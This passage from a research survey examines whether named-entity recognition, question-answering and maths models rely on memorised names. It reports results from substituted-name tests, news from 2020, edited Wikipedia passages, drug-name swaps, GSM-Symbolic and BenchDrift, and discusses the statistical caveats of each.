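3. They kept a sentence if a widely used tagger from Stanford labelled the name incorrectly with a confidence above 0.85, while a simple tagger that saw only the context was clearly right.
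4. A person checked the sentences and removed 1.3% of them for wrong labels or insufficient context.

The result is 5,275 sentences, each with a one-word name of a person, place or organisation. A control set has 5,192 sentences in which the same names have their expected types, such as *Obama* for the president. People wrote all these sentences and nobody replaced a name, so the test avoids the implausible combinations that substitution can create.

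The table gives F1 for models trained on CoNLL-2003. The first three feed vectors from a pretrained language model into a new recurrent network. The last two fine-tune SpanBERT, a version of BERT.

| Model | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair vectors | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| ELMo vectors | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| BERT vectors | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-base | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
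| BERT-large | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

The high control scores rule out Wikipedia's style as the cause of the errors. All the models found the boundaries of over 99% of the NRB names, so their errors were in assigning the type.

These results support something close to Lin and colleagues' claim for the three recurrent networks, but not for the last two models. A model that always chose the type suggested by the name would score near zero on NRB, so BERT's score of 75 means it usually followed the context. Its errors on the other quarter are still hard to excuse, since the words next to the name were enough for a very simple tagger and a human checker to label it correctly. BERT may have had some advantage because its pretraining text included Wikipedia, though without type labels.

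Ordinary benchmark scores did not predict these differences. The model with Flair vectors had the highest score on CoNLL-2003 and the lowest on NRB. In RockNER, the six models ranked in the same order before and after the changes, but the NRB result shows that this doesn't hold for every kind of changed or specially selected test.

The examples in NRB were also chosen because a model got them wrong, but that model was the Stanford tagger, which isn't one of the five in the table. NRB scores show how well models handle misleading names when the context is clear. They don't estimate how often such names occur.

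Ghaddar and colleagues trace BERT's advantage to its pretraining, in which it had to predict hidden words from the words around them. When they trained BERT for NER from random weights, keeping only its pretrained word vectors, its NRB score fell to about the level of the recurrent networks, and its benchmark scores fell by 12 to 15%. NRB scores barely changed when they used BERT-large instead of BERT-base, or when they trained on OntoNotes, which is four times as large as CoNLL-2003.

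### Training models to depend less on names

If dependence on names causes these errors, training that makes names a less reliable guide should reduce them. Ghaddar and colleagues tried three methods on BERT-large:

- **Masking** adds copies of training sentences in which a blank replaces a name.
- **Freezing** leaves the lower half of BERT unchanged, to preserve what it learned from predicting hidden words.
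- **Adversarial noise** adds a learned vector to the input for some names, so that they resemble names of another type.

| Training | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | Control set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 |
| Masking | 92.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 |
| Freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 | 98.4 |
| Adversarial noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 |

NRB errors fell by more than half while the benchmark score stayed the same. This is good evidence that dependence on names caused many of the errors, since two of the methods act directly on the names and neither adds new text. The result also means that CoNLL-2003 scores don't show whether a model often or seldom ignores contrary context. Ghaddar and colleagues machine-translated the test into seven other languages, and the methods helped there too. BERT's NRB scores in those languages ranged from 54.3 to 72.3 before the training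 and from 59.6 to 81.6 after it.

A harsher test swapped names of any type across CoNLL-2003 but left the labels in place. The three methods together raised BERT-large's F1 from 25.5 to 38.6. Both scores are low partly because many sentences no longer contain enough information to determine the correct label. Ghaddar and colleagues give the example "James won the league", where only the name shows that the winner is a person rather than a team.

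Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa-CRF with three kinds of extra data, but the gains were much smaller. Entity switching replaces a name with one of the same type from another training sentence. Random masking replaces the letters of a name with random ones but keeps the capitalization. Mixing up takes one sentence up to and including a name, then adds the part of another sentence that follows a name of the same type.

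| Training data | Original test | Names changed | Context changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |
| Entity switching added | 91.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 | 59.1 |
| Random masking added | 92.6 | 66.3 | 86.4 | 60.0 |
| Mixing up added | 92.0 | 61.1 | 86.9 | 56.5 |

Random masking worked best, and Lin and colleagues suggest that it exposes the model to more varied names and makes it attend more to the context. The model's loss from context changes grew slightly, from 5.2 to 6.2 points, as expected if it relied more on context. But random masking recovered only 2.9 of the 29 points lost to new names. Either it taught the model little about using context, or most of the loss has other causes, such as longer names or sentences that don't determine the type.

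Even the 2.9-point gain may not come entirely from better use of context. Lin and colleagues attribute it mainly to more accurate types, but the share of replaced names that the model didn't mark fell by 2.7 percentage points, while the share with the right span but the wrong type fell by only 1.4. Training on random strings can teach a model that odd capitalised words are often names without teaching it to infer their types. The filter on names could also have contributed, because the names were chosen partly on the basis of RoBERTa-CRF's mistakes, and a retrained version would get some of them right just by making different mistakes.

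Srinivasan and Vajjala compared two ways of training on changed sentences by testing the models on the sets that combine masked context words with shuffled names. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on the changed sentences alone, while retraining starts again with both the original training data and the changed sentences. The table gives F1 averaged over ten runs for the two new versions.

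| Dataset and test | Existing model | Fine-tuned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 English, original | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| CoNLL-2003 English, changed | 82 | 87 | 87 |
| CoNLL-2003 German, original | 83 | 84 | 89 |
| CoNLL-2003 German, changed | 75 | 81 | 85 |
| MultiCoNER Hindi, original | 62 | 64 | 70 |
| MultiCoNER Hindi, changed | 48 | 55 | 58 |

These gains are poor evidence of whether models rely on the name or the context. Srinivasan and Vajjala trained models on 60% of each changed test set and tested them on the other 40%. Shuffling had put the same names in both parts, so a model could improve on the second part by memorising names from the first. The training sentences were also slightly altered copies of sentences in the original test, which may explain some of the rise from 83 to 89 in German and from 62 to 70 in Hindi.

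For reading comprehension, Yan and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can depend on a name. It may use learned facts about the person or place, or it may only do better on familiar names. Replacing a name with another answer from the same test makes those facts unhelpful but keeps the name typical of the dataset. On SearchQA, this lowered exact match by 13.4 points for RoBERTa and 12.9 for SpanBERT. Using less familiar names from databases lowered it by another 6.7 points for RoBERTa but only 2.4 for SpanBERT. SpanBERT therefore seems to rely on learned facts about as much as RoBERTa does but to handle unfamiliar names better.

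Yan and colleagues also continued SpanBERT's pretraining for 8,000 steps, training it to predict hidden names, and then trained it on each question set as usual. Exact match rose from 57.9 to 59.3 on SearchQA with database names, and from 51.9 to 55.5 on TriviaQA with random strings. The same number of steps with ordinary hidden words lowered these scores to 57.0 and 48.1, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. On SQuAD, where SpanBERT had lost little from renaming, the score with database names fell from 84.9 to 84.3. The gains were small, and some weren't statistically significant.

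### Replacing the type labels with symbols

Large language models can do NER by copying out a sentence with tags around the names. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, asked whether such models succeed only because they memorised which label belongs to which name. They trained eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and replaced the type labels with arbitrary letters (A for organisations, B for people, C for locations and D for miscellaneous names). In one version the instructions explained the letters, and in the other the models had to learn their meaning from the training examples.

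The table gives the average change in F1 compared with ordinary labels. CleanCoNLL is a corrected version of CoNLL-2003.

| Dataset | Letters explained | Letters only |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | −0.17 | +0.01 |
| CleanCoNLL | −0.04 | +0.02 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models recognise names and don't rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. The experiment rules out only a narrow form of memorisation, in which a model has stored the label "LOC" with *Baghdad* and can't adapt when the label changes. The names stayed the same, so a model that already classifies Baghdad as a place only has to learn that the label for places is now C, and it can do so without using the rest of the sentence. Even a lookup table of training names would score the same with the letters as with the original labels.

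Entity substitution does the opposite by changing the name and keeping the label. A model that learns new labels well in the test with symbols could still fail on a city it has never encountered, and the reverse is also possible.

Zhan and colleagues also found that the models did far worse with only five examples in the prompt and no NER training. They argue that a model with memorised labels should have done well even then. But a model can know many names without knowing a dataset's labelling rules, such as CoNLL-2003's practice of labelling *Italian* as miscellaneous.

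Their own error analysis suggests that knowledge of names still matters. LLaMA-3.1-8B found the rugby player *Marcello Cuttitta* in "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", where an older BERT-based system missed him. They credit LLaMA's wide knowledge of the world. LLaMA also labelled *Permian* in "Permian cash prices" as a location instead of the dataset's label, miscellaneous, which they attribute to its prior association of the word with a region.

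## Results on newly collected and naturally edited text

A drop on generated sentences matters to users mainly if models also do worse on new text that people wrote. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) tested Stanza and Flair, two of the systems in the OntoRock comparison, on news from 2020. Both lost about five F1 points, slightly less than the six or seven they lost with Srinivasan and Vajjala's randomly generated names and far less than the 31 they lost with OntoRock's selected names, though OntoRock uses a different dataset. RoBERTa lost nothing on the 2020 news. But natural text sometimes causes the larger drop. Question answering models trained on Wikipedia lost much more on product reviews than BERT had lost on Wikipedia passages with renamed answers.

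### CoNLL-2003 models on news from 2020

Nearly all the articles in the CoNLL-2003 test set are Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 1996. To build a new test set, CoNLL++, Liu and Ritter collected Reuters stories from the same three days of 2020 and drew articles at random until they had about as many tokens as the original (46,587 versus 46,435).

They labelled the stories themselves and mixed in articles from the old test to check that they were following the same rules. Their labels on those articles matched the published ones with an F1 of 95.5. On articles that both of them labelled, they matched each other with an F1 of 96.2. The old test still differed from the new stories in that 71 of its 231 articles are lists of sports results or betting odds, which contain about 46% of its names. Leaving those lists out did not affect the results.

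Liu and Ritter trained more than 20 models on the original training data from 1996. None was pretrained on text from the period of the new test. The table gives F1 scores for nine of the models.

| Model | 1996 news | 2020 news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.00 | 72.57 | −18.43 |
| Stanford NLP | 88.28 | 76.58 | −11.70 |
| Flair | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.15 |
| Stanza | 91.50 | 86.75 | −4.75 |
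| BERT-base | 91.38 | 87.73 | −3.65 |
| BERT-large | 91.77 | 89.93 | −1.84 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.59 |
| T5-3B | 92.59 | 93.21 | +0.62 |
| LUKE | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.04 |

The drop for BiLSTM-CRF, an older recurrent network, may be partly due to the particular implementation, since a closely related model lost only 5.9 points. The gains at the bottom of the table may also be partly due to the new labels. One person supplied most of them, so they may be more consistent than the old ones, which would raise the score of any good model. It is safer to conclude that RoBERTa, T5-3B and LUKE had no measurable loss than that they improved.

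The ranking changed considerably. Stanza fell eight places and Flair seven, while the second-largest T5 model rose eleven. Many of the models score between 91 and 93 on the old test, so differences of a few points on the new one can reorder them. Flair scores higher than BERT-large on the old test but lower on 2020 news. OntoRock, by contrast, left the order of its six models unchanged.

### Overfitting or the passage of time

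A lower score on a new test does not have to mean that the text has become harder. Researchers had been choosing methods by their scores on the same CoNLL-2003 test for almost 20 years, and this can push up scores on that test without making the models better at anything else, which is called adaptive overfitting. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, divide the difference between two tests into three parts:

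old score − new score = overfitting + distribution shift + chance

Overfitting is how much the old score exceeds what the model would score on unlimited text of the same kind. Distribution shift is the difference between the model's scores on unlimited text of the old and new kinds. The last part is the error from testing on only a sample of the new kind, which is usually small with thousands of examples.

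Liu and Ritter looked for overfitting in two ways. If it were common, gains on the 1996 test should come with smaller gains on the 2020 test. A line through their results has a slope of 2.7, so each extra point on the 1996 test goes with 2.7 extra points on the 2020 test. The slope can't rule out overfitting by itself, because many of the stronger models also had more recent pretraining text, which would raise their 2020 scores and make the line steeper.

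For the second check, Liu and Ritter reshuffled all the CoNLL-2003 articles into new training, development and test parts, and retrained 17 models. An overfitted model should do worse on the reshuffled test, but 15 of the 17 did better. Liu and Ritter acknowledge that their one reshuffle may have produced an easy test. This would not be surprising, because the original training stories are from August 1996 and the test stories from December, while reshuffling puts stories from the same days, with many of the same names, into both training and test. An easier test could hide a small amount of overfitting, but probably not enough to explain the larger drops.

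Liu and Ritter therefore attribute most of the loss to time, particularly the age of the pretraining text. Their best evidence comes from ELMo, a set of word vectors from a recurrent language model. When they trained ELMo on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of a corpus of mostly 2007 to 2011 news, its F1 on the 2020 test rose from 87.1 to 90.8, with almost no change on the 1996 test. Training Flair on newer text narrowed the gap between its scores on the two tests from 5.2 points to 2.5, but more than half of that narrowing came from a lower score on the 1996 test.

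The evidence for RoBERTa is much weaker. Liu and Ritter continued its pretraining on news from a single year, for each year from 2007 to 2019. The resulting models scored between 92.7 and 93.3 on the 2020 test, a range no larger than the variation between runs for some of the models. RoBERTa's original pretraining already included text from as late as 2019, so training it further on 2007 news may not have made it much more out of date. The age of the pretraining text also isn't the only factor, since BERT-base lost twice as much as BERT-large despite being pretrained on the same text.

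RoBERTa's result is evidence against heavy dependence on the names in its NER training data. With only a tenth of that data, the base version scored 88.3 on the 1996 test and 88.5 on the 2020 test. But it may have learned many of the 2020 names during pretraining. Liu and Ritter do not establish how much of the drift comes from new names and how much from changes in the language.

### New questions for SQuAD models

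Miller and colleagues had earlier done something similar for SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset built from Wikipedia. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, giving the crowdworkers who wrote the questions the same instructions and interface. They collected questions on new Wikipedia articles and on text from three other sources, matching passage length each time.

They then ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard. F1 has a different meaning here. It measures the word overlap between the model's answer and an accepted answer, averaged over the questions. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in the new scores that is explained by a linear function of the old scores.

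| Source of passages | Questions | Average loss, models | Loss, people | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Reddit posts | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 |

The small loss on new Wikipedia articles is good evidence that years of competition had not inflated the SQuAD scores by much. The loss on Reddit posts and reviews is large, and human scores show that unanswerable questions are not the cause. The researchers themselves answered about 1,000 questions from each set after practising on 500. They did almost as well on the reviews as on the new Wikipedia articles, while the models scored about 16 points lower on the reviews.

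The models' ranking mostly held. BERT-large ranked eighth on both the old test and the Amazon reviews, while XLNet fell from first to fifth. The stronger models also lost less. On the reviews, an older network called BiDAF fell 21.0 points, from 77.2 to 56.2, while a version of XLNet fell 9.2, from 94.9 to 85.7. The gaps between models widened on both the reviews and OntoRock.

The original XLNet was an exception. It lost nearly 10 F1 points and 40 points of exact match on the *New York Times* passages, although a close variant did not. Miller and colleagues suspected that unusual punctuation characters caused the drop, but replacing them didn't help. A high benchmark score is therefore a good guide to performance on new text for most models, but it can be badly wrong for an individual model.

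Scores on generated tests were less predictable. Miller and colleagues also ran their models on AddSent, an older test in which a program adds a distracting sentence to each passage. AddSent counts a model's worst result from up to five versions of each passage, and R² fell to about 0.72. With one version chosen at random, R² was 0.79, still lower than for any of the newly collected sets, so choosing the worst version explains only part of the difference. The distracting sentences seem to affect models in ways that ordinary new text does not, though replaced names may not have the same effect.

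Renaming the answers in SQuAD would have given little indication of how much accuracy models lose on reviews. BERT lost only 2.4 points of exact match in Yan and colleagues' test with real names, while the models Miller and colleagues tested on reviews lost an average of 24.8 points. Many of those models were weaker than BERT, but BERT-large still lost 11.9 points of F1 on the reviews.

### Passages that Wikipedia's editors changed

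Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, so it contains pairs of passages that differ only by somebody's edit. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used them to test 42 models on nine reading comprehension datasets. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Compare each version of an article with the one before it, and collect the paragraphs that an editor modified.
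2. Find the benchmark's passages among the earlier versions.
3. Replace each passage with its edited version, picking one at random if there are several.
4. Keep a question only if every accepted answer still appears in the edited passage.

The questions and accepted answers stay the same. The edits range from corrected grammar and added facts to vandalism.

On the full SQuAD sets, these edits made almost no difference. Sixteen BERT-family models lost between 0.2% and 1.0% of their F1 on SQuAD 1.1. Wu and colleagues then searched for edits on which such models failed and collected 234 of the questions into a challenge set. The table compares the two results for six models.

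| Model | All edited passages | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.6% | −32.4% |
| BERT-large | −0.6% | −16.1% |
| SpanBERT-large | −0.5% | −15.2% |
| DeBERTa-large | −0.5% | −15.2% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | −0.5% | −12.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.3% | −11.9% |

People made all the edits in both columns, so using natural edits does not prevent selection effects. A reader who saw only the challenge set would think that routine editing often makes these models fail.

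Large language models were not used in the selection, but they also did worse on the edited challenge passages. The share of GPT-4o's responses that contained an accepted answer fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 92.3% to 81.6%. Faulty passages may explain some of this loss. Wu and colleagues had people check 210 edited passages from SQuAD 2.0 that had caused errors, and 86% were still valid. If the challenge set had a similar share of faulty items, even a perfect reader could lose up to 14%, which is more than GPT-4o's relative loss of 7.8%.

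The largest decline on any full dataset was on DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic. Thirteen language models lost an average of 22% on it, compared with 4% to 13% on the six other datasets. Wu and colleagues interpret the decline as a weakness in the models' reasoning, but the edits may have made some of the original answers wrong. Correcting one figure in a passage can change the result of a calculation, even if the old answer still appears somewhere in the text, and their human check did not cover DROP.

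In SQuAD 2.0, the effect of an edit depended mainly on its location. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases that all the BERT-type models got right both before and after the edit, but in only 34.5% of the cases where an edit caused an error. The kind of edit made little difference, and improvements to the text could cause errors just as vandalism could. This is a reason to expect that substituting context words at random positions will cause only small drops in performance, because many of the changed words will be irrelevant to the answer.

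Wu and colleagues also retrained models on passages altered by 13 programs that change letters or words. This often helped with the natural edits, sometimes more than training on other natural edits did, so the two kinds of change have something in common. But a smaller drop in F1 between original and edited passages doesn't always mean a model has improved. After BERT-large was trained on natural edits, its relative drop on the challenge set shrank slightly, from 16.1% to 15.8%, while its F1 fell on both the original passages (83.7 to 80.1) and the edited ones (70.2 to 67.5).

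### Seen and unseen names in unaltered text

Researchers can also look for dependence on familiar names by scoring seen and unseen names separately, which requires no new or edited text. For *Padārtha*, the classical Sanskrit benchmark, the researchers sampled test verses to include rare names. In the test set, 50% of name mentions do not occur in the same form in the training data, close to the 48% in CoNLL-2003. The table gives recall with five broad entity types.

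| System | Seen names | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|
| MuRIL, trained on the benchmark | 80.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the benchmark | 81.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five examples | 30.4% | 17.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, trained on the benchmark | 77.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B, five examples | 59.3% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, five examples | 86.3% | 67.2% |

Training on the benchmark raised Gemma's recall by 17.7 points on seen names and 0.7 on unseen ones. It raised Qwen's by 51.4 and 7.3 points. If the models had mainly learned how Sanskrit sentences introduce a name, recall on unseen names should have risen much more. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models given five examples worked in two stages, while the trained models worked in one.

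The gap is far wider than in English, where Taillé and colleagues' BERT-based system had an F1 of 82.2 even on entirely new names. Sanskrit script has no capital letters to mark a name, and the benchmark counts descriptions such as *Vṛkodara* ("he of the voracious appetite") as names. The two human annotators agreed on spans with an F1 of only 81. Gemini's pretraining data may also have included the *Mahābhārata*, the epic that supplies the verses, so some of the names counted as new in the benchmark may have appeared in that data.

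Bai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Better Than You Think*, report a comparable breakdown for English. They gave GPT-4o each test sentence with eight similar sentences from the training data, and divided the unseen names by whether the words in them occur in the training data. Scores are out of 100.

| Dataset | Seen name | Unseen name, familiar words | Unseen name, unfamiliar words |
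|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 95.5 | 84.9 | 91.2 |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | 86.0 | 65.5 | 76.1 |
| TweetNER7 | 71.1 | 45.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-4o was not specifically trained on these datasets, but it did better on seen names. The eight examples may sometimes have contained the same name with its label. Names that occur in both parts of a dataset also tend to be well known, so the gap may partly reflect how often they appeared in GPT-4o's general training data.

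More surprisingly, unseen names with unfamiliar words were easier than those made of familiar ones. An unfamiliar capitalised word is probably a name, but a word like *Brown* or *Company* is often something else, and the boundaries of a name made of ordinary words may be less obvious. The share of familiar words in a test's names is therefore an unreliable measure of how hard the names are. Bai and colleagues raised the OntoNotes scores for unseen names by choosing better examples and having GPT-4o reconsider doubtful words, but names with unfamiliar words still scored higher, at 79.7 against 72.4.

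### What each method can isolate

Real text needs no artificial replacements, but it differs from the old test in many ways at once. Miller and colleagues tried to find out why models did so much worse on Reddit posts than on Wikipedia articles. They estimated that differences in the kinds of answers, such as the share that were names or numbers, would lower scores by two to three points, but the actual loss was 14.0 points. Differences in sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and differences in the reasoning required predicted almost none. The loss was measured reliably, but none of these differences explained it well.

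Substituting names can isolate their effect, but the result depends on the list the names come from, and some of the new sentences are ones nobody would write. Wikipedia edits fall between substitution and newly collected text, since people wrote both versions and most of the passage stays the same. But one edit can change several things at once, and the method works only for benchmarks built from Wikipedia.

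Liu and Ritter left open why Flair scored 92.5 on the 1996 stories but 87.3 on the 2020 ones. A researcher could investigate this by putting names from the 1996 training data into the 2020 stories and testing Flair again. If the score rose to about 92, unfamiliar names would explain most of the loss. If it stayed near 87, the cause would more likely be the wording or subjects of the stories. Some of the altered sentences would be implausible, such as one in which a politician from 1996 approves a Covid vaccine. Shuffling the 2020 names among the 2020 stories would give an estimate of how much such implausible sentences lower the score by themselves.

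## Changed names and wording in benchmarks for large language models

For most of the NER models in the earlier sections, researchers could count how many test names also occurred in the NER training data. Developers train large language models on enormous collections of web text and often don't publish the contents. Popular benchmarks are on the web too, so a model's training data may include the test questions and answers.

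A lower score on changed questions can therefore have several causes. The original question may have been in the training data and the model may have partly memorized the answer, in which case the original wording should score higher than almost any new version. The model may be sensitive to wording in general, in which case the original has no special advantage and rewording should turn some wrong answers into right ones. Or the new question may be harder, in which case a model trained on neither version would also do worse on it. Zhan and colleagues' NER test, which replaces labels with letters, can't separate these causes because it leaves the names and sentences unchanged.

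### Two names for the same drug

A brand name and a generic name can refer to the same drug, so swapping them shouldn't change the correct answer to a medical question. For example, *Tylenol* is acetaminophen, so the right treatment for an overdose should be the same whichever name is used. In 2024, Gallifant and colleagues tested language models with such swaps in biomedical benchmarks and, in their paper's title, described the models as "surprisingly fragile to drug names". They built the RABBITS dataset for these tests. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) reuses the dataset for a different task and reports 3,680 expert-checked pairs of a product name and a code in an international drug classification.

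Entity substitution normally changes who or what a sentence is about, but swapping two names for the same drug doesn't. An error after the swap could mean that the model had memorised the original question or that it can't identify the drug by its other name. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by first asking the model which drug each name refers to, then scoring only the questions whose drug names it identified correctly.

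The swap can also change how hard a question is. Many generic names have an ending shared by a class of drugs, such as *-olol* for beta blockers, so a generic name can contain a hint that the brand name lacks. Models do use such hints, and *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that they rely too much on the names of Chinese drugs to identify the ingredients.

### Names and numbers in school mathematics

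Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, changed names and numbers separately. They took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template. They replaced the numbers and the names of people, foods and currencies with variables, and set conditions to keep the answer a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them. They also reviewed ten versions of each template by hand.

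Changing the names in an arithmetic problem does not change the answer, so it should not affect a model that can solve the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores still varied from set to set when only the names changed, but the original score was much closer to the middle of the new scores than when the numbers changed. Changing the numbers lowered average scores and increased the variation, and changing both names and numbers strengthened both effects. They published these comparisons only as a graph.

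The next table gives the results for nine of the models when both names and numbers changed. The last column is the variation that chance alone would produce if a model had the same probability of success on every question.

| Model | 100 original questions | Average of 50 new sets | Standard deviation of the new sets | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
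| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models' training data included GSM8K questions. They also hypothesise that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

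### Chance and larger numbers

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov dispute both the surprise at the variation and the evidence for a drop in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, its score on *N* questions has a standard deviation of

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *N*)

With *p* = 0.82 and 100 questions, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The observed variation is smaller than the formula predicts for all nine models in the table, as expected if some questions are nearly always easy for a model and others nearly always hard. The variation is therefore not evidence of fragile reasoning, since a model that made occasional arithmetic slips would vary just as much.

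The dispute about the drop is over how to treat the original score. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original one as if it were exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, the average of the new sets has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so a gap of 5.9 points looks very large. But the original 88% comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of 3.2 points. A second approach includes both errors, which makes the gap about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under this approach, but they doubt that more statistical testing would add much to their main argument. The second approach is the right one for judging whether new questions are harder for the model in general, because chance also affected its score on the originals. Even these error bars may be slightly too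 narrow, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the common formula for them understates the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

A more sensitive analysis accounts for which original question each new one comes from. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and let each template have its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change, including Phi-3.5-mini. With 20 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The other 12 models may still have a small drop that 100 original questions are too few to detect.

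The new questions also contain larger numbers. In the one template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print in full, a child has 62 toys in the original question and between 100 and 500 in the new versions. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get all three of that template's calculations right. With more realistic ranges, the estimate for Phi-3.5-mini rose from 82.1% to 86.6%, an increase close to the model's whole drop on the benchmark, but the estimate for Llama3-8B-instruct rose only from 98.2% to 99.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues had also tested arithmetic with numbers of this size and found it nearly perfect, except for Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium.

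Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the shift towards larger numbers occurs across the dataset, not just in one template. When they adjusted for this shift, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also tested four rewritten versions of the worked examples that precede each question. In five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any version. They think that only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, were simply reproducing learned patterns.

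The best-supported result about names in *GSM-Symbolic* is that changing them makes scores vary no more than expected by chance and has little effect on the average. Scores dropped more when the numbers were changed, and for some models those drops reflect harder arithmetic. Nearly all the models involved date from 2024 or earlier, and Długosz and colleagues tested none with more than 30 billion parameters.

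### Newer models and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy when they added a clause that shouldn't affect the answer, rather than when they changed names or numbers. With additions such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. The forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a repeat of this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added clauses were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. These caused drops similar to the original ones. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were irrelevant and kept 117. On those, the models lost between zero and two points.

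This supports the view that many of the original errors were reasonable readings of ambiguous questions. But the audit may also have made the test too easy. If one model finds a clause obviously irrelevant, other models probably find it easy to ignore, so the filter could remove difficult but fair questions along with the ambiguous ones. OntoRock's filter worked in the opposite direction, keeping the names that models got wrong. The choice of auditor also mattered, since Claude Opus 4.6 would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. With only 117 questions, the test could miss a real drop of a few points.

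The post gives no separate result for changed names. The closest evidence on 2026 models is still *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, in which four of five models lost accuracy when pseudonyms replaced the characters' names.

### BenchDrift: many versions of one problem

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, built a system called BenchDrift to measure how far a score depends on the wording of the problems. Language models fill all four roles in it:

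1. The **generator**, Mistral Large, rewrites a benchmark problem in several ways.
2. The **validator**, GPT-OSS-120B, discards any version that no longer has the original answer.
3. The **target** is the model under test. It answers the original problem and every remaining version.
4. The **judge**, Llama-3.3-70B, marks the answers, accepting "a dozen" for "12".

The program chooses from 32 kinds of change based on what the problem contains. These changes include switching between active and passive voice, replacing an entity, retelling the problem for a chef or a farmer, and breaking it into a series of smaller questions. After validation, 3 to 92 versions of each problem remained, with an average of 20.2.

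The eight targets are open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Each answered 500 problems from GSM8K, 500 from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and 500 from MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). A problem counts towards the worst-case score if the model gets the original and every new version right, and towards the best-case score if it gets at least one of them right. Each table cell gives the worst-case, reported and best-case accuracy, in that order.

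| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 / 94.8 / 99.0 | 23.4 / 81.2 / 97.0 | 16.2 / 61.8 / 93.6 |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 / 93.4 / 99.2 | 21.4 / 80.6 / 95.6 | 15.2 / 58.8 / 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 / 87.6 / 98.2 | 15.2 / 68.0 / 94.8 | 7.8 / 49.4 / 82.4 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2 / 86.2 / 98.2 | 13.6 / 64.4 / 95.0 | 3.4 / 43.8 / 85.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 / 82.6 / 97.4 | 16.4 / 62.2 / 92.6 | 0.8 / 26.0 / 69.6 |
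| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 / 48.0 / 88.8 | 21.0 / 72.0 / 95.4 | 2.4 / 38.0 / 75.8 |
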